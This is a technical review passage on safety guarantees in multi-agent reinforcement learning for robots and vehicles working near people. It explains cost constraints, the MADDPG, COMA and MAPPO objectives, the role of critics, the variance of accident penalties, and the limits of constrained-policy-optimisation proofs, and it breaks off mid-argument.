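# Safety guarantees in multi-agent reinforcement learning when agents share an environment with people

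## Agents, costs and people: the concepts needed

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots or driverless vehicles, learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. Training adjusts their behaviour until it earns a high average numerical reward. Intended uses include drone swarms, road traffic and automated warehouses, and people are often within reach of the machines on roads and in warehouses. A high average reward does not protect these people, so researchers have added limits on harm, either during training or in the finished machines, and have proved theorems about many of these limits. How useful such a theorem is to a person nearby depends on what the agents are assumed to know when they act, how "safe" is defined, and how people are represented in the mathematics.

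### One agent

A single robot carrying bins through a warehouse can be modelled as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the robot and its surroundings are in some state s (positions, speeds, the load), and the robot takes an action a, such as changing speed. The environment returns a reward r(s, a), perhaps 1 for a delivered bin, and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. The robot chooses its actions using a rule called the policy, or actor, which gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Today the policy is usually a neural network.

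The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect from a given state onward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it as

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where E is the average over many runs and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has less than one per cent of the weight of an immediate one. That is harmless enough for bins. It turns out to matter for injuries.

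Nobody can compute V exactly for a realistic robot, so actor-critic methods learn an estimate of it, called the critic. After each step, the algorithm takes the reward just received, adds the critic's discounted estimate for the new state, and subtracts its estimate for the old one. If the result is positive, the action turned out better than expected and training makes it more likely. If the result is negative, training makes the action less likely. The algorithm also uses this difference to correct the critic. After training, the robot needs only the actor.

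### Several agents, each with a partial view

With four robots in the warehouse, the model is a Markov game, in which all agents act at once and their joint action determines the rewards and the next state. The agents may have different or even opposed rewards, but a robot team normally shares a single reward.

A Markov game in its plain form lets every agent see the whole state, which robots between tall shelves cannot do. The usual model for a team with limited sight is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, the model keeps the states, joint actions and shared reward of the team game and adds a set of possible observations for each agent, with a probability for each combination of observations. An agent's policy then works from its own history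 hᵢ, the record of what it has observed and done so far. The joint policy is the product of the individual ones,

π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × …,

so each robot draws its action independently, given its history, with no shared random signal. This is a product policy. If one robot has seen a worker step into the aisle and another has not, nothing in the model passes the news along, unless the designers add communication.

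Only tiny problems can be solved exactly, because the computation needed to find an optimal joint policy grows roughly doubly exponentially in the worst case. Practical systems use approximate solutions, and most rely on centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm has access to every agent's history, action and observation, the joint reward, and possibly the true underlying state. In operation, each agent has only its own history. Many CTDE methods put the extra information into a shared critic, which they can discard after training. Amato notes that nobody seems to have defined CTDE formally, and takes it to cover any information or coordination that is available during training but not during execution.

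From one robot's point of view, the other three are part of the environment, and that environment changes as they learn. An action that was good an hour ago, because the robot opposite used to give way, may be bad now that it has stopped giving way. This is called nonstationarity, and it can keep simple methods from ever converging. If the other robots' policies stayed fixed, the robot would face an ordinary single-agent problem with hidden variables. Access to the other agents' actions during training helps an algorithm tell a change in a teammate from a change in the world. When training stops and the policies freeze, the robots become predictable to one another again, at least statistically, but a worker in the same aisle keeps learning.

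### Adding costs

A constrained Markov game adds a second set of numbers to the first. Besides the reward, the environment emits a cost when something unsafe happens, and each cost has a budget. The idea is older than deep learning: *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites work by Altman and Shwartz from 2000. In the version that Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, made standard for learning teams, the agents maximise

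J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to

J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ c,

with one such inequality for every cost of every agent. R is the shared reward, C a cost and c its budget. A joint policy that meets all the inequalities is feasible.

Two details of this definition matter when people are present. In the formulation of Gu and colleagues, each agent's policy takes the full state as input, which is much more information than a robot in a Dec-POMDP has. Each cost also belongs to a single agent and depends on the state and that agent's own action. The worker is affected by the total number of contacts, but if each of the four robots may touch the worker an average of 0.1 times per shift, all four can stay within their limits while the worker is touched an average of 0.4 times per shift.

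Harm can also come from a combination of actions that are each safe alone. Gu and colleagues give the example of two cars that each decide to cross an unprotected junction, unaware of the other. One remedy is to define a cost for the whole team. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) does this for robots that carry a payload together, where a crash between the payload and an obstacle is hard to attribute to any one robot. A team cost measures the joint harm, but the training algorithm must still work out whose behaviour should change. If it attributes the cost equally to all the robots, their corrections can conflict and leave them deadlocked in front of the obstacle.

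### Four meanings of "safe"

The inequality J_C ≤ c limits an average. Suppose the limit for the whole team is 0.1 contacts with the worker per shift. Ignoring discounting, that permits ten contacts over 100 shifts, and they can be distributed in very different ways.

| Contacts over 100 shifts | Average per shift | Shifts with any contact | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten shifts with one contact each | 0.1 | 10% | 1 contact |
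| Two shifts with five contacts each | 0.1 | 2% | 5 contacts |
| One shift with ten contacts | 0.1 | 1% | 10 contacts |

An expected-cost constraint cannot tell these apart. Most people who had to work the shifts could.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability of harm by requiring the system to stay in a safe set of states for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. They point out that this is not equivalent to limiting expected cumulative cost. In the table, with δ at 5 per cent, the first pattern fails and the other two pass, although its worst day is the mildest of the three. Under this measure, a shift with ten contacts counts the same as a shift with one.

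Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit on the expected number therefore also limits the probability, but not the reverse. If a policy averages 0.1 unsafe steps per shift, the chance of any unsafe step in a shift is at most 10 per cent. This holds only for an undiscounted count, but the standard definition of expected cost discounts later steps. Suppose a robot makes one decision per second with γ = 0.99 and hits the worker once every shift, at about step 500, a little over eight minutes in. Its discounted cost is roughly 0.007, so the policy stays within a budget of 0.1 even though it injures someone every shift. Some methods avoid this problem by summing the safety cost without discounting, as Zheng and colleagues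 do, so a violation weighs the same whenever it occurs.

The strictest of the four meanings is a state-wise constraint, a condition that must hold at every step of every run. In the notation of Wachi and colleagues, the cost at each step h must satisfy P[ C(s_h, a_h) ≤ ξ ] = 1, where ξ is the highest cost allowed. If the condition is "no contact", all three patterns in the table violate it. A similar-looking formula in the same survey, E[ C(s_h, a_h) ] ≤ ξ_h for every h, is far weaker. It limits only the average cost over runs at each step, so single runs may exceed the limit. The phrase "at every time step" in a paper's abstract could describe either constraint.

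Safety can also mean a low rate of unsafe events in tests. Zheng and colleagues report a "safe-success" rate, which credits a run for doing the task safely. In the payload task, their method's rate is 1.6 to 5.1 times that of other constrained methods. Such rates are useful for comparing algorithms, but they are evidence about the situations tested, and limited evidence even there, because a team with a 3 per cent chance of contact per shift would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 independent shifts without contact.

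The phrase "with high probability" can also be confusing, because in a theorem it may not refer to the chance of harm. In the main safety result of Mestres and colleagues, it refers to the random runs from which the algorithm estimates its costs. If those samples are representative enough, every policy produced during training stays close to its limit. That limit may itself be on the chance of a collision, so the guarantee can involve two probabilities, one inside the other. The outer one, which is the confidence that every policy stays close to its limit, falls as the number of training updates grows.

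### Three ways to represent a person

Every expectation and probability so far is taken over the actions of both the worker and the robots, so the model has to include the worker. There are three common ways to do this.

The simplest way to model a person is to treat them as part of the environment. The worker's movements become part of P(s′ | s, a), like the friction of the floor. This assumes that the probability of each human action in a given state is fixed. The assumption fails if the person tires, grows careless or learns to exploit the robots' caution, unless the state records those changes. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) begins with a two-player Markov game in which human and robot have separate rewards, then assumes that the human's policy is stationary, which reduces the game to an ordinary Markov decision process for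 the robot. Much training in simulation does the same with a training partner, a simulated policy that stands in for the person. In *BCR-DRL* (2024), the partners for the cooking game Overcooked are models that imitate recorded human players, and the claimed robustness depends on behaviour patterns being consistent between training and testing.

The person can instead be an agent in the game, whose policy the designers model explicitly. A robot can then reason about what the person wants and how they will respond to its moves. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), the person pursues one goal from a finite list. The goal stays fixed for a period, and the robot cannot observe it. Other models give the person a reward function and a degree of rationality. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware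 Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) makes the probability of a person's trajectory proportional to exp(βR), where R is the person's reward and β ranges from zero (uniformly random movement) to infinity (perfect optimisation).

These models make strong assumptions. A worker who walks down the aisle while reading a scanner is neither moving at random nor playing a game with the robot. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) identifies a difficulty that remains even if the person is fully rational. When the person's and the robot's rewards differ, the game has many equilibria, and the robot cannot know which one the person is using.

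The remaining option is to treat the person as an outside input at run time. The system measures where the worker is and responds, without modelling why they are there. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) takes this approach with a robot that slows down when a human enters a shared area, though it also assumes that the system can find out which operation the human is doing. Designs that aim for guarantees at every step use bounds instead of probabilities. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) assumes that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second, based on the machinery standard ISO 13855, and that measurement errors and delays have known maximums. If sensing and braking together take half a second, the robot must allow for 0.8 metres of human movement.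 The framework does not need to predict what the worker will do, but it assumes that they will not run at the robot or actively move into contact that would hurt them.

Earlier work in robot planning treated the human either as an adversary or as a Markov chain, a process with fixed probabilities. In *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains*, Muvvala, Wells and colleagues (2024) propose games that include chance, which cover both cases and need fewer assumptions. These games require extra computation, which they reduce by two orders of magnitude but do not eliminate.

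A single robot team may use more than one of these representations. For example, it can learn with a training partner and then run with a filter that checks each action against the worker's measured position. Any claim about the team's average cost then depends on how closely the partner resembles the worker. The filter's guarantee depends on the speed bound and the sensors, so it needs separate evidence.

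## What the standard training objectives optimise and omit

The best-known actor-critic methods for training a team are MADDPG, COMA and MAPPO. All three use centralised training with decentralised execution and maximise an expected sum of discounted rewards. Harm affects that sum only if the designers include it in the reward. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) says that few people still use MADDPG and COMA, though both have been influential, and that MAPPO performs very well on the standard benchmarks.

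### MADDPG: a critic for each agent

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, designed multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG) for agents whose rewards may differ or conflict. Each agent i therefore has its own critic and maximises its own expected return,

Jᵢ = E[ Σ γᵗ rᵢᵗ ].

"Deterministic" means that the actor μᵢ outputs a single action for each observation, such as an exact speed, instead of a probability for each possible action. During training, the agents add random noise to these actions so that they try new things. The algorithm saves every step in a replay buffer, a store of what all the agents observed, did and received, and later draws random batches from it. For each saved step it computes a target for agent i's critic,

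y = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(x′, μ₁(o₁′), …, μ_N(o_N′)),

where x′ is the information from all agents at the next step and oⱼ′ is what agent j observes then. (In practice the target uses slightly outdated copies of the critic and the actors, which keeps it from jumping about.) The algorithm moves the critic's estimate Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) towards y. It then changes the actor in the direction

∇Jᵢ ≈ E[ ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇ₐᵢ Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) ], with aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ).

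The second factor is the change in estimated return if robot i went slightly faster while the other robots' actions stayed the same. The first factor translates that change in speed into changes to the weights of the actor's neural network.

These formulas can account for harm only through the reward, rᵢ. Lowe and colleagues included a collision penalty in the reward for one task, cooperative navigation, in which the agents must spread out to cover a set of landmarks. After training with MADDPG, teams of three still collided an average of 0.209 times per episode, and teams of six 1.366 times. When each agent learned separately with DDPG, the single-agent method on which MADDPG builds, the figures were 0.375 and 1.585. Each collision only lowers the reward, so better optimisation leads to fewer collisions, but the objective sets no limit on their number.

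In another of the paper's tasks, predators chase a faster prey and earn a reward each time they collide with it. Against prey trained with DDPG, predators trained with DDPG made contact 9.4 times per episode, and predators trained with MADDPG did so 16.1 times. MADDPG had reduced collisions in the navigation task, where they were penalised.

The original method's experiments used a discount factor of 0.95, so a collision with a person 100 steps ahead has about 0.6 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. The actor also uses only the latest observation, so a robot that saw a worker walk behind a shelf two seconds ago chooses its action as if it had not. Amato notes that such memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history, and that the flaw is easy to fix by giving the actor its history as input.

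### COMA: whose action made the difference?

If a whole team shares one reward, a robot that drove perfectly may be discouraged because another robot hit a rack. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, address this with a method known as COMA. The team maximises J = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], and a single critic Q(s, a) estimates the return of each joint action. For each agent, the algorithm compares the action taken with what the agent would have achieved on average by acting differently while its teammates' actions stayed the same:

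Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, aᵢ′)),

where the sum runs over the agent's possible actions aᵢ′, and a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone else. The subtracted term is the counterfactual baseline. As with a single agent, a positive result makes the action more likely.

Suppose a robot can cut through an aisle where a worker is picking stock, for an estimated return of 8 before any penalty for contact, or wait, for a return of 5. Cutting through carries a 2 per cent chance of contact, and the penalty for contact is 100 points, so the expected return is 6. If the robot currently chooses each option half the time, COMA's baseline is 5.5. Cutting through then has an advantage of +0.5 and waiting has −0.5, so training makes the robot more likely to cut through. COMA's assignment of responsibility is correct here, because the robot's own choice creates the risk and the calculation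 includes that risk in full. But the 3 points gained by saving time outweigh the 2 points of expected harm. Waiting has the higher expected return only if the penalty exceeds 3 / 0.02 = 150 points.

The baseline does not change the method's objective. Because it does not depend on the agent's own action, its average contribution to the update is the baseline multiplied by the gradient of the sum of the action probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. Foerster and colleagues use this to show that the convergence result for single-agent actor-critic methods also holds for COMA. Under several conditions, including a critic that learns much faster than the actors, training approaches a local maximum of expected return, but the theorem does not cover any particular event within a run.

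"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" reports experiments in the combat game StarCraft in which the team's reward at every step was the damage it inflicted minus half the damage it took. The team also received 10 points per kill and, for a win, 200 points plus its remaining health. Even without those bonuses, the team gains reward from an exchange in which it takes 1.9 points of damage for every point it inflicts. That weighting is sensible for a war game, but a designer who adds injuries to a warehouse robot's reward also has to choose a weight, and the algorithm will accept injuries when the other rewards outweigh the penalty.

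### MAPPO: smaller steps towards the same goal

Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, or MAPPO, adapts the popular single-agent method PPO. In the version of Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, the team again maximises a discounted shared reward, J = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sᵗ, aᵗ) ]. A central critic estimates the value of a situation, and the algorithm uses it to compute an advantage A, the amount by which things went better than expected. For each action in a batch, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The actor maximises the average of

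min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

plus a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. The function "clip" replaces a ratio outside the stated range with the nearest end of that range.

With ε = 0.2, if an action had probability 0.10 and turned out well, raising its probability above 0.12 does not increase the objective any further in that update. This prevents a lucky batch from changing the policy too much. It also helps the other agents, which are learning at the same time and whose teammates could otherwise change abruptly. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping ε below 0.2 because larger values often led to worse final results. They found that 0.05 made learning slower but steadier.

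Clipping limits only how fast the policy changes, so it is not a safety feature, although the word "proximal" and the talk of stability can make it sound like one. If a shortcut past the worker keeps producing positive advantages, ten successive 20% increases raise its probability from 0.10 to 0.62. HATRPO and HAPPO, two related methods that update one agent at a time, have a proof that each update improves the joint return when agents can see the full state, but the proof also covers only reward.

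| Method | Quantity it maximises | What the critic receives in training | Distinctive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | each agent's expected discounted reward | all agents' observations and actions | one critic per agent, replay buffer |
| COMA | the team's expected discounted reward | joint action and global state | counterfactual baseline |
| MAPPO | the team's expected discounted reward | global state, often with local observations | clipped policy update |

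All three methods also explore during training. MADDPG adds noise, MAPPO rewards variety, and COMA keeps a minimum probability on every action. In the StarCraft experiments, the sum of COMA's minimum probabilities fell from 0.5 to 0.02 over 750 episodes. Agents therefore try every available action now and then, including the most dangerous one. This is harmless in a simulator, but it is a strong reason not to run these methods from scratch beside a real worker.

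### What a fully informed critic contributes

A critic that receives every agent's observations can take account of a worker whom one robot cannot see, but it still estimates expected reward, so it does not necessarily make the team safer. Lowe and colleagues justify this kind of critic on the narrower ground that it makes estimation more stable. Giving it the teammates' actions removes the nonstationarity they cause while learning, because the probability of the next state, given the current state and everyone's actions, is the same whatever policies produced those actions.

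Even during learning, a central critic helps less than researchers once assumed. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) proved that, once the critics have converged, a central critic gives the actors the same update on average as separate critics that each receive only one agent's history. The local critic's estimate is the central critic's estimate averaged over what the teammates might have seen and done. A decentralised actor has to average over those possibilities anyway, because it cannot see which one occurred when it acts.

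Their second theorem is that updates from the central critic vary at least as much as updates from local ones. They illustrate it with a breakfast game. One agent picks cereal or pickles, the other picks milk or vodka, and cereal with milk earns 3 while cereal with vodka earns 0. If the second agent chooses at random, a local critic assigns cereal a value of 1.5. A central critic distinguishes the two cases and assigns 3 or 0, so the first agent's update varies with its teammate's choice.

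Because the two kinds of critic give equal updates on average, a central critic also cannot help a team escape a poor convention. In the Climb Game, two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 11 if both choose the first, but lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. Against a partner who chooses at random, the first action is worth (11 − 30 + 0) / 3, or about −6.3, and the third is worth about 3.7. Both agents therefore come to choose the third action, which earns them 5. The central critic quickly learns that the first action earns 11 when both agents choose it, yet in 50 runs per method, teams trained with either kind of critic settled on 5.

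In that game a heavy penalty pushed the agents towards caution, as a safety engineer would want, but in Dec-Tiger it did not. In Dec-Tiger, two agents face two doors, one hiding treasure and the other a tiger, and can listen for clues before opening. Opening different doors loses them 100 points, and opening the tiger's door together loses them fewer. The agents that Lyu and colleagues trained with a central critic stopped listening and both opened an agreed door on the first step, which avoids the worst penalty but meets the tiger about half the time.

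Experimental results on which critic is better are mixed. In most domains that Lyu and colleagues tested, the two performed similarly. In three navigation tasks where agents need to coordinate only briefly to avoid collisions, training with local critics reliably produced good policies, while some runs with a central critic did not. Foerster and colleagues got better results with central critics in StarCraft. Yu and colleagues found little difference in StarCraft, but in the card game Hanabi they found a difference that grew with the number of players: with two players the average scores were 23.89 for the central critic and 24.00 for the local one, and with five players they were 23.04 and 20.75. A plausible explanation is that central critics are easier to train accurately when teammates' policies keep changing, and that this sometimes outweighs their noisier updates. The choice of critic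 affects how well the team learns its objective but does not change the objective itself.

A central critic that receives the simulator's true state but not the agents' histories could make a team less careful around people. Many implementations use this kind of critic. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves that it can bias the updates without limit when agents have only a partial view. Amato explains the problem with the tiger example. A critic that receives the tiger's true position learns only two values, one for each door, and listening changes neither, so listening appears worthless. Similarly, a robot that slows down at a blind corner to look for people gets no credit from this critic for what it finds out, and the delay reduces its reward. Both works recommend giving the critic the histories as well as the state, which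 removes the bias.

### Why not make accidents very expensive?

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) shows why subtracting a very large number from the reward whenever someone gets hurt causes problems when accidents are as rare as they should be.

Suppose a run without an accident earns a return between −1 and 1, and a run with an accident earns −r. A careful driving policy never crashes and averages m. A more aggressive one crashes with probability p and otherwise averages m + g. Its overall average is about m + g − pr, so it scores higher than the careful policy whenever r is less than about g/p. Because g can be as large as 2, a penalty of 1/p is not enough to rule out the aggressive policy, and designers must set r far above 1/p to hold the accident probability to p.

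Now consider the variance of the return R, which determines how many runs are needed to estimate its average. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the average of R². The average of R cannot be further from zero than pr + (1 − p). Hence

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²,

and for small p and r at or above 1/p, the first term dominates, so the variance is roughly pr².

When p = 10⁻⁶ and r = 10⁶, the lowest penalty worth considering, the variance is about 10⁶ and the standard deviation about 1,000, while good and bad accident-free driving differ by at most 2. The standard error of an average over n runs is 1,000/√n, so reducing it to 0.1 takes 10⁸ runs. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below.

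| Accident probability p | Penalty r | Standard deviation of return | Runs for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10³ | about 32 | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ | about 1,000 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁷ | about 10,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | about 32,000 | 10¹¹ |

The last row uses the accident probability that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest as a target. In their merging task, a run lasts about 250 steps, or 25 seconds, so 10⁸ runs take 2.5 × 10¹⁰ steps, or about 79 years of driving. Large simulators can produce that many steps, but this is two and a half times the longest training run in Yu and colleagues' experiments. The runs would also yield only one estimate of the average return of one fixed policy, while training needs a new gradient estimate after every update.

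At a realistic batch size of 10,000 runs, about 99 per cent of batches contain no accident, so the penalty has no influence on learning in those. In a batch with one accident, the penalty lowers the average return by 100 points, which outweighs everything else the agents could learn from that batch.

Standard methods for reducing variance do not help much. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a baseline is itself hard to estimate, because the estimate relies on the same highly variable returns. In MAPPO's clipped objective, once an update has cut the probability of a bad action by a fraction ε, reducing it further in that update does not improve the objective, whether the penalty was ten points or a million. Any method that learns from sampled accidents must also wait for one to occur, which takes 1/p runs on average, where p is the probability of an accident in a run.

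Designers can get around parts of the variance argument by starting simulated runs in dangerous situations, so that accidents come up often, but they then need to know how common those situations are in reality. They can also penalise near misses, which are frequent enough to learn from, but this changes what the system is trained to avoid. A robot may learn to keep two metres away from workers in ordinary circumstances and still have a rare failure that no near miss precedes. An accident penalty alone is therefore an impractical way to reach very low accident rates by ordinary sampling, though the collision figures for MADDPG suggest that penalties do some good against common and minor harms.

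A well-chosen penalty also guarantees only that the best policy is safe, and training may not find that policy. Amato knows of no method for partially observed teams that learns without a model and reliably finds the global optimum. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measures the shortfall for inspection and maintenance, using four-component systems small enough that a near-optimal central plan can be computed. When all four components had to work, the trained teams' results were on average 0.3 per cent worse than that plan. When any one component was enough, each agent's best action depended heavily on the others, and the average gap was 10.3 per cent, or 6.3 per cent for the best method. These gaps are in expected maintenance costs, including penalties for system failure. Nobody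 was at risk in the simulations, but a team that misses the optimum for a cost it samples constantly is unlikely to do better on one it samples once in a million runs.

### Moving the constraint out of the learned part

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the safety condition should not be learned. They split the driving policy into a learned part and a planner that involves no learning. The learned part chooses what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and for each nearby vehicle whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep a distance from it. The planner turns these into a path for the next second by solving an optimisation problem, which penalises departures from the Desires but allows them. The safety requirements are hard constraints, so the path may not leave the road or come close to another vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same moment.

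The learned part can then train on ordinary rewards, such as those for comfort and completing a merge, without a million-point penalty disrupting the estimates. If its output is reckless, the planner searches for the closest alternative that satisfies the constraints.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that the split always ensures functional safety, but the constraint on other vehicles uses their predicted positions. If a driver brakes or swerves unexpectedly, the car can satisfy every constraint and still hit that driver's vehicle. The guarantee also needs at least one path that meets all the constraints, which may not exist once another car has cut in. The experiment does not test either condition. It shows cars merging from both sides of a road in simulation, relies on proprietary software, and reports no accident rate. The researchers call it a demonstration. The split does turn an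 intractable estimation problem into questions about prediction and braking, which engineers can examine separately.

### When the other agent is a person

The difficulties so far would exist even in a warehouse with no people. Another difficulty arises when designers train the robots with a simulated worker and then put them beside a real one.

A critic estimates the return when everyone follows a particular set of policies. Lyu and colleagues show that the central critic converges to the true expected return under the joint policy that generated its training data. If a training partner stood in for the worker, the partner's policy is part of that joint policy. In MADDPG, the partner's next action is one of the actions μⱼ(oⱼ′) in the formula for the target y.

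Suppose a robot and a worker approach the same crossing. Going first gains the robot 1 point if the worker gives way and loses it 50 if the worker does not, while waiting gains 0. The training partner gives way 99 per cent of the time, so going first is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49, and the robot learns to go. A real worker reading a scanner gives way 90 per cent of the time, so going first is worth 0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 50 = −4.1. The learned action is badly wrong for this worker, even though the critic's estimate of 0.49 was correct for the training partner. Waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of giving way drops below about 98 per cent.

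A central critic only partly avoids this problem. It receives the other agent's action as an input, so it can distinguish a worker who steps forward from one who stops. The stationarity argument of Lowe and colleagues also extends to people in one respect, because the same state and movements lead to the same probabilities for the next state whether the worker is simulated or real. But the critic's value also covers all later steps, and is estimated as if the training partner's policy governed them. Its estimates are also poorly supported for actions that the partner seldom or never took, since the replay buffer contains few or no examples of them. And the robot cannot observe the worker's choice when it makes its own, so training fits its action to the mix of choices that the partner made.

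Small differences in behaviour add up over a run. If at each step the person has a 1 per cent chance of doing something the partner would not have done, the chance of at least one departure in 250 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. After the first departure, the robots may face situations they never met in training. Most departures will be harmless, but the critic's estimates don't show which ones are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a related worry that small errors can accumulate into large ones in policies that imitate human drivers. Many training partners are also imitations of people.

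Lowe and colleagues recognised part of the problem, warning that agents can overfit to their competitors' behaviour and fail when the competitors change strategy. They therefore train several sub-policies for each agent and pick one at random for each episode, so that every agent encounters some variety in the others' behaviour. In a game where agents try to keep an adversary from finding a target, an adversary trained this way spent 5.55 frames per episode at the target against agents with a single policy and 4.44 against agents also trained with several, which suggests that varied training helped against an unfamiliar opponent. However, all the sub-policies came from the same algorithm and rewards, and a distracted or curious person may not behave like any of them.

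Dropping the Markov assumption does not remove the mismatch either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that their policy gradient estimate is correct on average over training runs, even if other road users' behaviour depends on more than the current state. In their demonstration, the other drivers in those runs were simulated agents that had first imitated people and then practised against one another for ten rounds.

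Experiments with human participants have measured how much performance changes when a person replaces the training partner. Even without those measurements, the theoretical point affects how to interpret an accident rate from simulation. Suppose a team completes the 10⁸ runs in the penalty example and its accident probability with the training partner is one in a million. If a real worker does something unfamiliar in one run out of a thousand, and one in a hundred of those runs ends in an accident, the accident probability with the worker is about eleven in a million.

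## Proofs that average cost stays within budget during training

Some methods accept only policy updates that keep expected total cost within a budget, instead of penalising injuries in the reward. Researchers first proved that such updates exist for a single agent and then extended the argument to teams. The best-known result for teams is a theorem for multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), under which reward never falls and every cost stays within budget after every update. However, the theorem's bound is too loose to use at common settings, the practical algorithm departs from it, and one step of the published proof is wrong but can be repaired.

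### One agent: estimating the cost of an untried policy

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of a factory robot arm that could harm people nearby while it learns to assemble a product. They wanted every policy the robot tries during training to keep its average cost within the budget. But nobody knows the cost of a new policy until the robot runs it, which is when someone could get hurt. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) therefore estimates the cost of the new policy π′ from data collected with the old policy π.

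The estimate uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), the extra cost to expect from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. An exact identity connects the two policies:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ),

where the average is over the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes there. Those states are unknown in advance, so CPO substitutes the states that π visited. The result is called the surrogate cost. If the new policy sends the robot down a busy aisle more often, the robot will also meet more workers there, and the surrogate misses this effect.

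The error is small if the two policies are similar. Achiam and colleagues proved that the true change in cost is at most the surrogate change plus

2γε / (1 − γ)² × (average total variation distance between π and π′).

Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of π′. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. An update is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint if the sum of the old cost, the surrogate change and this error term is within the budget. If the first policy is within budget, such an update always exists, because leaving the policy unchanged qualifies.

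When γ is close to 1, the error term is so large that only tiny updates qualify. CPO drops it and instead limits the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between old and new action probabilities, to a small number δ. This limit is called a trust region. The guarantee then weakens to

J_C(π′) ≤ c + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted overshoot is about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100 under any policy, so every policy satisfies the guarantee. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO, has the same weakness when γ is close to 1. It also notes that its bounds, like CPO's, leave out the error from estimating costs and advantages from sampled runs.

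CPO performed much better than this bound suggests on tasks with simulated walking robots, where it held the cost close to the limit through most of training. For a margin of safety, Achiam and colleagues usually added to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. A fixed penalty was hard to set on the same tasks. With a coefficient of 1, a four-legged robot incurred very high costs, and with 5 it never learned to earn any reward. CPO is useful for training, but the evidence for its safety comes from these simulations, not from the theorem.

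### Why the robots update one at a time

A team can't just run CPO on every robot at once, because policy changes that each improve results alone can worsen them when combined. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose a number and the reward is the product. The agents draw their numbers at random around averages of −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. If the trust region lets each average move by 1, the first agent gains by moving to 0.75 and the second by moving to −0.75. Either move alone raises the expected reward to 0.1875, but both together lower it to −0.5625.

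If the first agent moves to 0.75 and the second then takes this into account, the second moves up to 1.25 instead, and the expected reward becomes about 0.94. Kuba and colleagues generalise this with the advantage decomposition lemma. For any order of the agents,

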